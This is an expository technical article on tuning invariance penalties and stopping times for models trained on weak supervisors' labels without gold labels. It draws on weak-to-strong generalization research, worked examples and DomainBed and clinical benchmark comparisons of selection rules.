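# Choosing hyperparameters for invariance methods when there are no gold labels

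## Weak supervisors, invariance penalties and the labels used to tune them

Invariance methods train a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Researchers developed these methods because models often do well on their training data and fail elsewhere. For example, a diagnostic system built on one hospital's records may not work at the next hospital. Every invariance method has settings, called hyperparameters, that somebody has to choose. The two that matter most here are the weight given to invariance relative to ordinary accuracy and the step at which training stops. The usual practice is to try several values and keep the model that scores best on trustworthy labels from the place where it will be used.

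Gold labels are sometimes unavailable. For example, in research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a strong model trains only on the labels of weaker supervisors. Hyperparameters then have to be chosen on some other basis.

### The weak-to-strong setup

Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate their behaviour, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could check reliably. They could not experiment on such a model, so they studied an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human rater.

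The researchers first fine-tuned (trained further) a small language model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels, which are labels trusted to be correct. Its predictions on new examples are the weak labels. The researchers then fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on gold labels instead, to measure how well it could do with correct labels. This score is the ceiling.

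The student may outperform its supervisor because a large model has already learned a good deal about the task from its general training, so the weak labels may only need to indicate which task to do. But Burns and colleagues describe the errors in weak labels as "instance-dependent". Because these errors depend on the item rather than occurring at random, a capable student can learn to reproduce them.

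The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student score}-\text{supervisor score}}{\text{ceiling score}-\text{supervisor score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on gold ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that, on one task, a small model (Qwen-1.8B) trained on gold labels reached 83.80% accuracy and a larger one (Qwen-14B) trained on gold labels reached 93.40%. If the larger model scored a hypothetical 88.60% after training on the small one's labels, its PGR would be 4.80 / 9.60, or 0.5. Each point of accuracy on this task changes PGR by about 0.10, so two hyperparameter settings whose students differ by two points of accuracy differ by about 0.2 in PGR.

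Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, this typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the supervisor and GPT-4 trained on gold labels, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that rewards confident predictions. The results were much worse on reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. *Trust Functions* (2026), a study of when a student should rely on a weak label, reports that later work has also fallen short of gold-label training.

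PGR itself depends on gold labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. It is a research measure that nobody could compute in the situation the research is meant to model. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this. They also disclosed that they had checked their student models against gold labels many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

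### Supervisors as environments

The basic setup has one supervisor, but in practice there are often several, such as models of different sizes, hand-written rules, language models acting as judges, and human experts. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write the labels of supervisor j as the truth plus an error, $g_j = f + e_j$. The obvious way to combine several $g_j$ is to average them, perhaps with unequal weights. RAVEN, the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), learns the weights while it trains the student. Invariance methods instead look for whatever stays the same from one supervisor to the next.

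Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used this idea in 2016, in a method that searches a list of measured variables for those whose relation to the outcome stays the same in every source of data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) extended it to neural networks, which work from raw inputs such as pixels. Their example is a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the classifier learns to call green landscapes cows and fails on a cow at the beach. If the pictures come from two countries, and the share of cows on grass is 80% in one and 90% in the other, then the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. Arjovsky and colleagues call each source an environment. They object to the common practice of shuffling all the data together because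 it destroys the information about which links vary.

In their example, a cause $X_1$ has variance σ², the outcome $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance σ², and a symptom $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. One environment has σ² = 10 and the other σ² = 20. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments. With both inputs, the best coefficient on the symptom is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, which leaves hardly any weight on the cause. The symptom is the better predictor in the training data, but the predictions go badly wrong when something disturbs the symptom.

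The same idea applies to weak supervision if we treat each supervisor's labels as one environment. If all the supervisors label the same items, only the relation between input and label changes across environments. For example, one supervisor might tend to mark long answers as correct, and another might tend to mark confidently worded ones as correct. Length then predicts only the first supervisor's labels and confident wording only the second's, while actual correctness predicts both. The hope is that a pattern that holds across supervisors is the truth, and that one supervisor's habit can be detected because it doesn't hold for the others.

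Something similar has been done with human labellers. In *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect*, Makantasis, Pinitas and colleagues (2022) had 50 people play three video games and rate their own excitement from the recordings, and treated each person as an environment. For each person, they computed whether each feature of the footage went up or down with the ratings. They dropped people whose pattern of signs was unlike the majority's, and kept a feature only if its sign was the same for at least a chosen share of the people. Removing the unusual raters improved the models by over 14% in one game and over 6.5% in the other two, but the models were tested on how well they predicted the ratings of the people who remained. Because there is no gold label for excitement, the gain shows that the remaining ratings were more consistent, not that they were more accurate.

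This hope can fail for two reasons. First, if all the supervisors share an error, a method that looks only at differences between them cannot remove it. Second, supervisors of unequal accuracy break the invariance assumption even when their errors are random. If one supervisor is right 90% of the time and another 70%, then among items whose true answer is "yes", the first labels 90% "yes" and the second 70%. The relation between truth and label therefore differs between the two environments, and a strict invariance requirement penalizes the truth as well.

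### Three training objectives

Let $R_k$ be the student's average loss (roughly, its error) on the labels of supervisor k, one of m supervisors. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, minimizes the sum of the $R_k$. Each objective below modifies that sum.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a gradient penalty, known as IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[R_k(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R_k(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

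Here Φ is the student and w is a dummy number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The penalty is large when rescaling the student's output would improve its fit to some supervisor's labels. The hyperparameter to choose is the penalty strength, λ ≥ 0.

For squared error, the gradient is $2(E[\Phi^2]-E[\Phi Y])$. If the student outputs the cause, $X_1$, both expectations equal σ² in either environment and the penalty is zero. If it outputs c times the symptom, $X_2$, the only non-zero c that makes the penalty vanish is 20/21 in one environment and 40/41 in the other, so no non-zero c works in both. A student that outputs zero for every item also has zero penalty, and only the loss term rules it out, so the balance between the loss and the penalty matters a good deal.

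Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, put the penalty on the losses directly. Their method is V-REx:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}R_k(\Phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\Phi),\dots,R_m(\Phi)\big)$$

The penalty grows as the student's losses on the different supervisors move apart. The setting to choose is β, the strength of the penalty. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and as β grows, training comes to focus entirely on making the losses equal.

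The last of the three is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large neural networks:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \max_{k}\ R_k(\Phi)$$

Robust optimization minimizes the student's worst loss on any one supervisor. It is not strictly an invariance penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the losses, so it need not discard a misleading pattern.

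Group DRO has no λ in its formula, but it still needs tuning. When Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks in the standard way, group DRO did little or nothing for the worst group on two of their three datasets, because such networks fit every group's training labels almost perfectly. It helped much more once they limited the fit, so the settings to choose are the strength of a penalty on large weights and the number of passes over the data. They also added a term C/√n for a group of n examples, with C to be chosen, but if every supervisor labels the same number of items, this term is the same for all groups and changes nothing. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), in which the groups are sets of people whose preferences train a language model, has a more direct counterpart to λ in χ, a number between 0 and 1 that moves the objective from the average loss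 to the worst group's loss.

In an invented example, student A has a loss of 0.20 on supervisor 1 and 0.40 on supervisor 2, while student B has a loss of 0.31 on both. Ordinary training selects A, with a total of 0.60 against 0.62. The variance of A's losses is 0.01 and that of B's is zero, so V-REx selects A if β is below 2 and B if β is above 2. Group DRO selects B. The losses don't show which student is better. A may have learned a habit of supervisor 1. Or supervisor 2 may be careless, with A close to the truth and B less accurate on good labels because its losses were evened out. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx does not distinguish a poor fit from noise in the labels and can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

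All of these objectives also require choosing when to stop training, as plain weak-to-strong training does. In one simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student outperformed its supervisor early on but got worse as training continued.

### Why the usual validation set fails

In ordinary machine learning, practitioners usually choose hyperparameters by setting aside part of the labelled data as a validation set, training a model on the rest for each candidate setting, and keeping the model that is most accurate on the validation set. The score used to choose the model, here validation accuracy, is called the selection criterion. This procedure works because the validation data resemble the data the model will be used on and because their labels are correct.

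Invariance methods are meant for cases where the target data do not resemble the training data. Colored MNIST, a test problem that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits, is one such case. A model must sort the digits into low and high. The digit's colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the target environment. Its shape matches the label 75% of the time in all three. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the target, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A validation set drawn from the training environments would have favoured the ordinarily trained model by about 17 points, despite its poor accuracy on the target.

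Weak supervision makes tuning harder because the only available labels contain the errors that the method is meant to remove. If a supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a student that copies it perfectly agrees with 100% of the held-out weak labels, while a student that is always right agrees with 80%. Any penalty strength that turned the student away from the supervisor's mistakes would therefore lower its validation score, and the tuning routine would tend to choose a penalty close to zero.

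Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that choosing hyperparameters is "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model", since every selection criterion assumes something about how the available data relate to the target. They concluded that an invariance method without a stated selection rule is incomplete. The rule matters in practice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts that most of the gains such methods had shown on Colored MNIST vanish when the target environment is not used for selection.

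A selection criterion for a weakly supervised student can draw on six sources of labels:

| Source | What the criterion scores | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Target gold labels | Accuracy in the target environment (oracle selection) | Missing by assumption |
| Held-out weak labels | Agreement with weak labels kept out of training | Rewards copying the supervisors' errors |
| Labels by supervisor | Agreement with each supervisor separately, or with one left out of training | Needs supervisors with different errors |
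| No labels | Agreement among models | Models can agree on a mistake |
| Gold labels from other tasks | Accuracy on a task with known answers | The best setting may differ between tasks |
| A few gold labels | Accuracy on a small trusted sample | Small samples give noisy scores |

The work described so far already uses several of these. Sagawa and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group a model handles worst, using a validation set with reliable labels for every group. In a simulation, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of the three training environments to choose λ. Krueger and colleagues tuned a simulated robot-control method on one task and used the same settings on two others. Li and Cai worked out how many trusted labels are needed to decide how far to rely on each weak supervisor. Their theory assumes that settings such as the stopping time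 do not depend on the labels, so it no longer applies if someone re-tunes the student for each mixture of supervisors.

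## How penalty strength and stopping time change what the student learns

When λ is zero, the student trains on the pooled weak labels as usual. As λ rises, the student stops using patterns that fit some supervisors' labels much better than others'. If λ is too high, it also loses correct answers, because guessing on every item keeps the penalty at zero too.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, expressed the same trade-off as a limit on the penalty. They minimize ordinary loss among students whose penalty is at most ε, so a small ε corresponds to a large λ. When the misleading pattern is a symptom of the outcome, or shares a hidden cause with it, their guarantee puts the student within a distance of order √ε of the right predictor, using a number of samples of order 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore requires a quarter of the ε and sixteen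 times as many samples. When only the mix of inputs differs between environments, ordinary and invariant training approach the same answer and neither has a clear advantage. In weak supervision, this case would correspond to supervisors who share all their errors but see different kinds of items.

### Three supervisors, one of whom supplies most of the labels

Suppose supervisors A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 10% of items, and their mistakes are independent. A supplies 80% of the labels, and B and C supply 10% each. The student can predict both the correct answers and A's mistakes.

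A student that always answers truthfully disagrees with each supervisor on 10% of items. A student that copies A never disagrees with A, but it disagrees with B whenever exactly one of A and B is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of items. The same rate applies to C. B and C each supply 10% of the pooled labels, so the copy disagrees with 2 × 0.1 × 18% = 3.6% of them, compared with 10% for the truthful student. Ordinary training therefore favours the copy.

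Suppose training minimizes the pooled disagreement plus λ times the variance of the three rates. The truthful student's rates are all equal, so their variance is zero and its total is 0.10. The copy's rates are 0, 0.18 and 0.18, with a variance of 0.0072, so its total is 0.036 + 0.0072λ. The truthful student has the lower total only if λ is above about 8.9.

That threshold depends on the supervisors' label shares and accuracy. If A supplied 60% of the labels, the threshold would be 3.9. If all three supplied equal shares, the copy's pooled disagreement would be 12%, and the truth would have a lower loss than the copy even without a penalty. Weighting the supervisors equally in the loss has the same effect, however many labels each one supplied. The threshold is about 6 when the supervisors are wrong on 20% of items and about 15 when they are wrong on 5%, because the variance shrinks faster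 than the gap in pooled disagreement, so a λ that is large enough for one set of supervisors can be too small for a more accurate set.

Training can also settle between the two students, on one that repeats a fraction q of A's mistakes and is otherwise right. It disagrees with A on 0.1(1 − q) of items and with B and C on 0.1 + 0.08q, so the quantity to minimize is

$$0.1-0.064\,q+0.0072\,\lambda\,q^2$$

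The best q is about 4.4/λ, or 1 if λ is below 4.4.

| λ | Share of A's mistakes copied | Student's true error | Disagreement with A | Disagreement with B and C | Pooled disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.4 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 8.9 | 50% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 22% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 4% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 9.7% |

Copying fades gradually as the penalty strength λ increases, but no finite λ removes it completely, because copying a small amount q lowers the disagreement in proportion to q and raises the variance only in proportion to q². The pooled disagreement also worsens as the student improves.

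If the student can also predict B's and C's mistakes, it can answer as the majority of the three would. It then disagrees with each supervisor on 9% of items. Because this rate is the same for all three, the variance is zero, and the student's penalized loss is lower than the truthful student's at every λ. It is wrong on the 2.8% of items where at least two supervisors are wrong, which is still much better than copying A.

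The useful range of λ has an upper end when the supervisors differ in quality. Let C be careless and wrong on a random 30% of items, and suppose again that the student can predict only A's mistakes. The truthful student now has disagreement rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, so the penalty raises its loss. Copying A no longer lowers the loss once λ reaches about 15. Above about 21, guessing on some items lowers the loss because it brings the three rates closer together, and at 43 the best student guesses on half of the items. The useful range is therefore narrow, and finding it requires knowing how often each supervisor is wrong. If C's mistakes follow a habit that the student can learn, a strict penalty can teach the student those mistakes, because adopting some of them evens out the rates with less added disagreement than guessing does. A student that adopts 37% of C's mistakes disagrees with each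 of the three supervisors on about 19% of items.

### Switching the penalty on late

Implementations of these methods often train for a while with little or no penalty and then raise λ to its full value. The reason lies in how training starts, and the cause-and-symptom example of Arjovsky and colleagues is enough to see it. Suppose the student outputs c times the cause $X_1$, starting from c = 0, when the right value is c = 1. Summed over the two environments (σ² = 10 and σ² = 20), and leaving out a constant, the IRMv1 objective is

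$$30\,(c-1)^2+2000\,\lambda\,c^2(c-1)^2$$

The second term is zero at c = 0 and c = 1, and rises and falls in between. If λ is below 0.12, gradient descent reaches c = 1. If λ is 1, it stops at about c = 0.016, where the student has learned almost nothing, even though the objective is far lower at c = 1. If the penalty stays off until c has passed 0.5, training reaches c = 1 for any λ.

The switching step is a second setting to choose, and it can be too late as well as too early. While the penalty is off, the student also learns patterns that vary between supervisors, and a large network that trains long enough may memorize every label. If each item has a label from only one supervisor, such a student matches every supervisor's labels on the training items. The variance of its losses and the IRMv1 gradient are then both zero, so the penalty has no effect when it is switched on. In the three-supervisor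 example, the telltale rates of 0%, 18% and 18% would show up only on items outside the training set.

### Patterns that the penalty can miss

A student whose invariance penalty is zero may still rely on patterns that vary between environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the strength of others changes from one environment to the next. They proved that, for linear students, satisfying the invariance requirement is enough to rule out reliance on the varying features if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, some student that uses the varying features satisfies the requirement and has a lower loss than the truly invariant student. Raising λ cannot help, because that student's penalty is zero.

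An example with two features and two environments shows why. Suppose the first feature has an average strength of 2 in one environment and 1 in the other, the second feature has the reverse, and the noise is the same in both. The sum of the features then has a strength of 3 in both environments, so it looks invariant. In a third environment where both features have a strength of 2, the sum would have a strength of 4 and no longer look invariant. By analogy, three supervisors could expose at most two separate habits. The analogy is loose because the inputs change between environments in this model, whereas supervisors may label the same inputs differently.

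The result is worse for nonlinear students. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed one that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. With 100 varying features, the student can differ from the invariant predictor on as few as four training items in a million, and the penalty shrinks with the square of that share. In a new environment far from the training ones, the student behaves like the ordinary model on almost every item. If the varying features also reverse their link to the label there, the student is nearly always wrong. The same argument covers penalties on the variance of the losses, such as V-REx. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that such a student exists and can score well on the objective, but not whether gradient descent tends to find it.

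### Group DRO and the perfectly fitted student

Group DRO has no penalty, but it has the same problem as a penalty switched on too late. Once a network fits every training label, its average loss and worst-group loss are both close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues showed how much limiting the fit to the training data can help. They tested a strong penalty on large weights on Waterbirds, which consists of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. With this penalty, group DRO reached 97.5% and 93.4% accuracy, respectively, on the worst group of the training data. This carried over to the test data, where worst-group accuracy was 84.6% on Waterbirds, against 21.3% for ordinary training, and 86.7% on CelebA, against 37.8%. Early stopping works in a similar way, by ending training before the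 fit becomes perfect.

The amount of regularization is hard to choose. In *What You See is What You Get* (2022), the gap between training and test worst-group accuracy grew as regularization weakened, for every regularizer tested, and it could start to widen very early in training. Test worst-group accuracy also fluctuated considerably between epochs, so the paper recommends using a validation set to decide when to stop.

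How much this affects weak supervision depends on whether the supervisors label the same items. If each supervisor labels different items, a large student can memorize all the labels. If all three label the same items, the student cannot match all of them where they disagree, so the worst loss stays above zero. When three supervisors are each wrong on an independent 10% of items, the lowest possible worst-case disagreement is 9%, which the student reaches by matching the majority vote.

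### Why the student learns the task first and the errors later

The clearest explanation comes from a simplified setting. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied networks in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second layer learns. The supervisor is a narrow network with the best second layer it could have, so it makes mistakes only because it is small. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's numerical predictions. After training time t, its output is

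$$f_t(x)=\sum_i\big(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\,a_i\,e_i(x)$$

The $e_i$ are basic patterns, $a_i$ is the amount of pattern i in the supervisor's predictions, and $\psi_i$ is how fast the student learns it. Simple patterns have a large $\psi_i$. For example, suppose the task lies in a pattern with ψ = 1 and the supervisor's error lies in one with ψ = 0.01. At t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the task and 5% of the error. At t = 500 it has learned 99% of the error as well.

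Early stopping is essential in this setting because the student trains on the supervisor's prediction for every possible input, so a student that fits those predictions perfectly becomes a copy of the supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette split the student's error into a part that falls over time as the student learns the target and a part that rises as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. The best time to stop is when neither part is large. If the target is scaled to size one, the student's error can at best be the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01. These results depend on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette did not prove for their networks, though it closely matched their simulations.

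The useful range of stopping times depends on the target. It starts once the student has learned the most complex part of the target and ends when the student begins to learn patterns at the limit of the supervisor's capacity, where the supervisor's mistakes are concentrated. If the supervisor can represent the whole target, stopping anywhere in this range gives a large improvement. The student can still fall short of the best result if the target mixes a simple pattern with a faint complex one, because in the time it takes to learn the faint part, the student also copies some errors on the main part. In one such case with 10-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants, the supervisor's error is about 10⁻³ and the best student's is 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁶ for a target with a single pattern. If the supervisor cannot represent part of the target, no stopping time improves the error by more than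 a constant factor.

*From Linear to Nonlinear*, by contrast, finds that early stopping is "not strictly required" when a student trains on a limited number of yes-or-no labels, because the student can fit every training label and still differ from the supervisor on new items. The study used artificial data in which an item may contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with random noise. The supervisor can learn only the easy signal, so it guesses on items that have only the hard one. It labels items with both signals correctly, and the student can learn the hard signal from these.

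What happens next depends on the number of weak labels, n. When labels are scarce, the student mostly memorizes noise, and training to the end can give a good or a bad result. The quantity that decides between them is

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d}$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of items with both signals, ‖ν‖ is the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma_p$ is the size of the noise and d is the number of dimensions. The fully trained student does much better than its supervisor when the quantity is above one constant, but not when it is below another. In the study's simulation, the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%. With 75 labels, the quantity was about 0.5, and the student fitted all its labels but did no better than the supervisor. With 2,000 labels, the quantity was about 13.5, and the fully trained student did better than the supervisor.

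Early stopping did matter with 20,000 labels, where the student performed well early on and then declined. At its best, it was nearly perfect on test items while its predictions still differed from many of its training labels. The study proved the early success but observed the later decline only in experiments. Its explanation is that items influence training less once the student fits them. Under the logistic loss used there, when the student matches an item's label with a score of 5, the gradient with respect to that score has size 0.007. When the student gives a mislabelled item the same score against its label, the gradient has size 0.993. One mislabelled item then outweighs nearly 150 correctly labelled ones, and the student starts to lose the hard signal.

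A second experiment used altered pictures of handwritten digits, with 300 passes over the data and no early stopping. The student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points above it with 1,000 and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. This fits the theory, but the results varied by one to four points between runs, so the evidence is weak.

In some settings, also, no stopping time is good enough. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) models brief training on weak labels as a weighted mixture of those labels and the student's original behaviour. Both are biased in this model, so the mixture generally stays biased whatever the weight and however many weak labels there are.

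All three analyses have a single supervisor and no invariance penalty, so they don't show how the best stopping time changes as λ rises. Anyone tuning an invariance method therefore has to search over both settings together.

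## How much reported gains depended on target-environment labels

Most papers that proposed invariance methods chose their settings on Colored MNIST by oracle selection, which means keeping the model that scored best on gold labels from the target environment. These labels never enter the training loss, but they determine the penalty strength and stopping time used for the published result. For weak supervision, the relevant gain is the one that remains without these labels. Several research groups measured it between 2020 and 2022, mostly on image classifiers.

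### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues flipped the labels of a random 25% of the images, so shape matches the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image to match the resulting label at a rate that depended on the environment.

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1's published accuracy in the target environment was about 50 points higher than that of ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* lists the IRM and V-REx papers among those that selected models on this dataset only by target-environment accuracy. In its own rerun, with 20 random settings per method, no method did significantly better than ordinary training when models were selected on validation data from the training environments.

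They also varied the share of reversed labels in the training data, where colour disagrees with the label on 15% of images on average. Once that share rose above 15%, colour became a better guide to the label than shape, and the accuracy of the selected models dropped sharply. When they instead made colour wrong on more than 25% of training images, shape became the better guide and accuracy recovered. Selecting on training labels works when the misleading pattern predicts those labels less well than the true pattern does. The earlier example of three supervisors fails this condition, because copying supervisor A matches the pooled labels better than the truth does.

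In another variation, both training environments had the same colour statistics, so an invariance penalty had no difference between them to use. Some methods still beat ordinary training, which the researchers attributed to early stopping on the validation score and to random differences between batches of training data. When the validation score comes from the target environment, some of a method's apparent gain may therefore come from the labels used to decide when to stop training, rather than from invariance.

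### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare methods under identical conditions. Its first version, from 2020, covered seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial. In Rotated MNIST, the digits are rotated by a different angle in each environment. The other five are VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita, DomainNet and PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches as its environments.

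They tested nine algorithms: ordinary training, IRM, group DRO and six others. Four of the six (DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD) push the network's internal features towards the same distribution in every environment. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG simulates the shift from one training environment to another. V-REx was not among the nine. *An Empirical Framework* reports that DomainBed later covered 15 methods and still showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

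For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment as the target, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and target. They used 80% of each environment's data for training or final testing and 20% for selection. They ran the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that the ranking would not depend on a single random draw. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

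They compared three selection rules:

- Training-environment validation pools the validation examples from all the training environments and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the target resembles the training data.
- Leave-one-environment-out validation trains each setting several times, each time without one of the training environments, and scores the model on the environment left out. It then retrains the setting with the best average on all of them. It assumes that the training and target environments come from one population of environments.
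- Oracle selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on validation examples from the target.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited oracle selection to one query per hyperparameter setting, or 20 per search. Each query evaluated only the final step of a training run, so target labels could not be used to choose when to stop. They pointed out that without some such limit, a researcher could train on the target data. They did not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods. Its results can be too high because it uses target labels, or too low because the query limit restricts how many settings a researcher may try.

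The table shows accuracy in the hidden environment for the three algorithms most relevant here. The "original target" is the Colored MNIST environment in which colour matches the label only 10% of the time. The column for the other six datasets is an average calculated from the published figures.

| Selection rule | Algorithm | Colored MNIST, original target | Colored MNIST, all three targets | Other six datasets | All seven datasets |
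|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | Ordinary training | 10.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| | IRM | 10.1% | 51.8% | 68.4% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 10.0% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | Ordinary training | 10.0% | 34.2% | 68.7% | 63.8% |
| | IRM | 10.0% | 36.3% | 67.3% | 62.9% |
| | Group DRO | 10.2% | 32.2% | 66.8% | 61.8% |
| Oracle selection | Ordinary training | 30.0% | 58.5% | 70.7% | 68.9% |
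| | IRM | 65.2% | 70.2% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| | Group DRO | 37.4% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 68.4% |

On the original target, IRM leads ordinary training by 35 points under oracle selection but by only 0.1 points under training-environment validation. Selecting with target labels also raises ordinary training from 10% to 30%, which may be one reason the gap here is smaller than the published 50 points.

Training-environment validation does much worse on one Colored MNIST target than its average over all three suggests. For ordinary training, the 52% average combines about 73% on two targets with 10% on the third. On the two easier targets, the remaining training environments have opposite links between colour and label, so colour is close to useless in the pooled data and any method learns shape. Leave-one-environment-out validation does worse on these two, at about 46% for ordinary training. It probably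 favours settings that learn almost nothing and guess, because a model trained on one colour link fails on the opposite one.

On the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, IRM and group DRO trail ordinary training under every selection rule. IRM's small overall lead under oracle selection, 69.2% against 68.9%, comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Target labels still helped on some natural images, raising the accuracy of ordinary training on Terra Incognita from 47.2% to 52.7%. They raised group DRO's accuracy by about as much and IRM's by less, so they did not help the invariance methods more than ordinary training.

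No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any selection rule. With training-environment validation, ordinary training also beat the best results published at the time on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2 points (for example, 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to a larger network, heavier data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They noted that the same changes might also improve the older methods. Some of the gains reported earlier had therefore come from comparison with a weak baseline, regardless of how the hyperparameters were chosen.

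### Why they called an algorithm without a rule incomplete

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold that every selection rule depends on an assumption about how the available data relate to the target. An invariance method already includes such an assumption, because it relies on some particular property staying the same across environments. This property differs between methods, so no single neutral way of tuning suits them all, and whoever proposes a method should also say how to tune it.

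Their other reason was fairness, since readers of a paper that does not explain how its researchers chose the settings cannot tell whether a gain came from the algorithm or the tuning, or whether the researchers used test data. They recommended that researchers label oracle results as such, state how much access to the target they allowed, and never compare an oracle-tuned method with a baseline tuned without the oracle. They accepted that a method without a good selection rule could be a useful step in a research programme.

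This argument does not establish which rule is right. They conceded that the assumptions behind both the methods and the rules are untestable before deployment. For weak supervision, the argument does suggest that a method that assumes supervisors make different mistakes should also use that assumption in its selection score, for example by comparing performance across supervisors.

### Hospital data and time series

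*An Empirical Framework* also tested whether a gold-labelled environment other than the target could guide selection. It used records of 30,680 intensive-care patients to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay, and chest X-rays to predict diagnoses. For the patient records, the training environments were hospitals in the American Midwest, West and Northeast, and the target was the South. For the X-rays, the training images came from Boston and Stanford, and the test images came from Alicante in Spain. Each task had one more environment, used only for choosing hyperparameters. For the patient records, this was hospitals with no recorded region, and for the X-rays, it was images from Bethesda.

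Models were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. On the X-ray task with eight diagnoses, ordinary training reached 0.862 when validated on the training environments and 0.845 when validated on the extra environment. The best of the seven other methods reached 0.857 and 0.860 respectively. A model trained on the Spanish X-rays reached 0.894, so improvement was possible, but no method consistently beat ordinary training.

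The Southern hospitals were not a real test of the method, because ordinary training on the other regions did as well there as training on Southern patients. Of the penalty strengths tried on these data, the best were so small that the method amounted to ordinary training. A strong penalty hurts performance when the target resembles the training data, so tuning must also be able to detect when this is the case.

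The choice of selection data mattered much more once the researchers planted a shortcut in the patient records. They added a copy of the outcome as an input and made it wrong 0%, 10% and 20% of the time in the three training regions, 50% in the selection environment and 90% in the target. With training-environment validation, ordinary training scored 0.305 on the target, IRM 0.347 and V-REx 0.349. With validation on the selection environment, they scored 0.678, 0.733 and 0.612. Ordinary training without the planted input scored about 0.87. Changing the selection rule raised ordinary training's score by about 0.37, whereas no method beat ordinary training by as much as 0.1 under the same rule. Scores under selection-environment validation varied between repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.087 for ordinary training and 0.142 for V-REx, so the differences between methods under that rule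 are unreliable.

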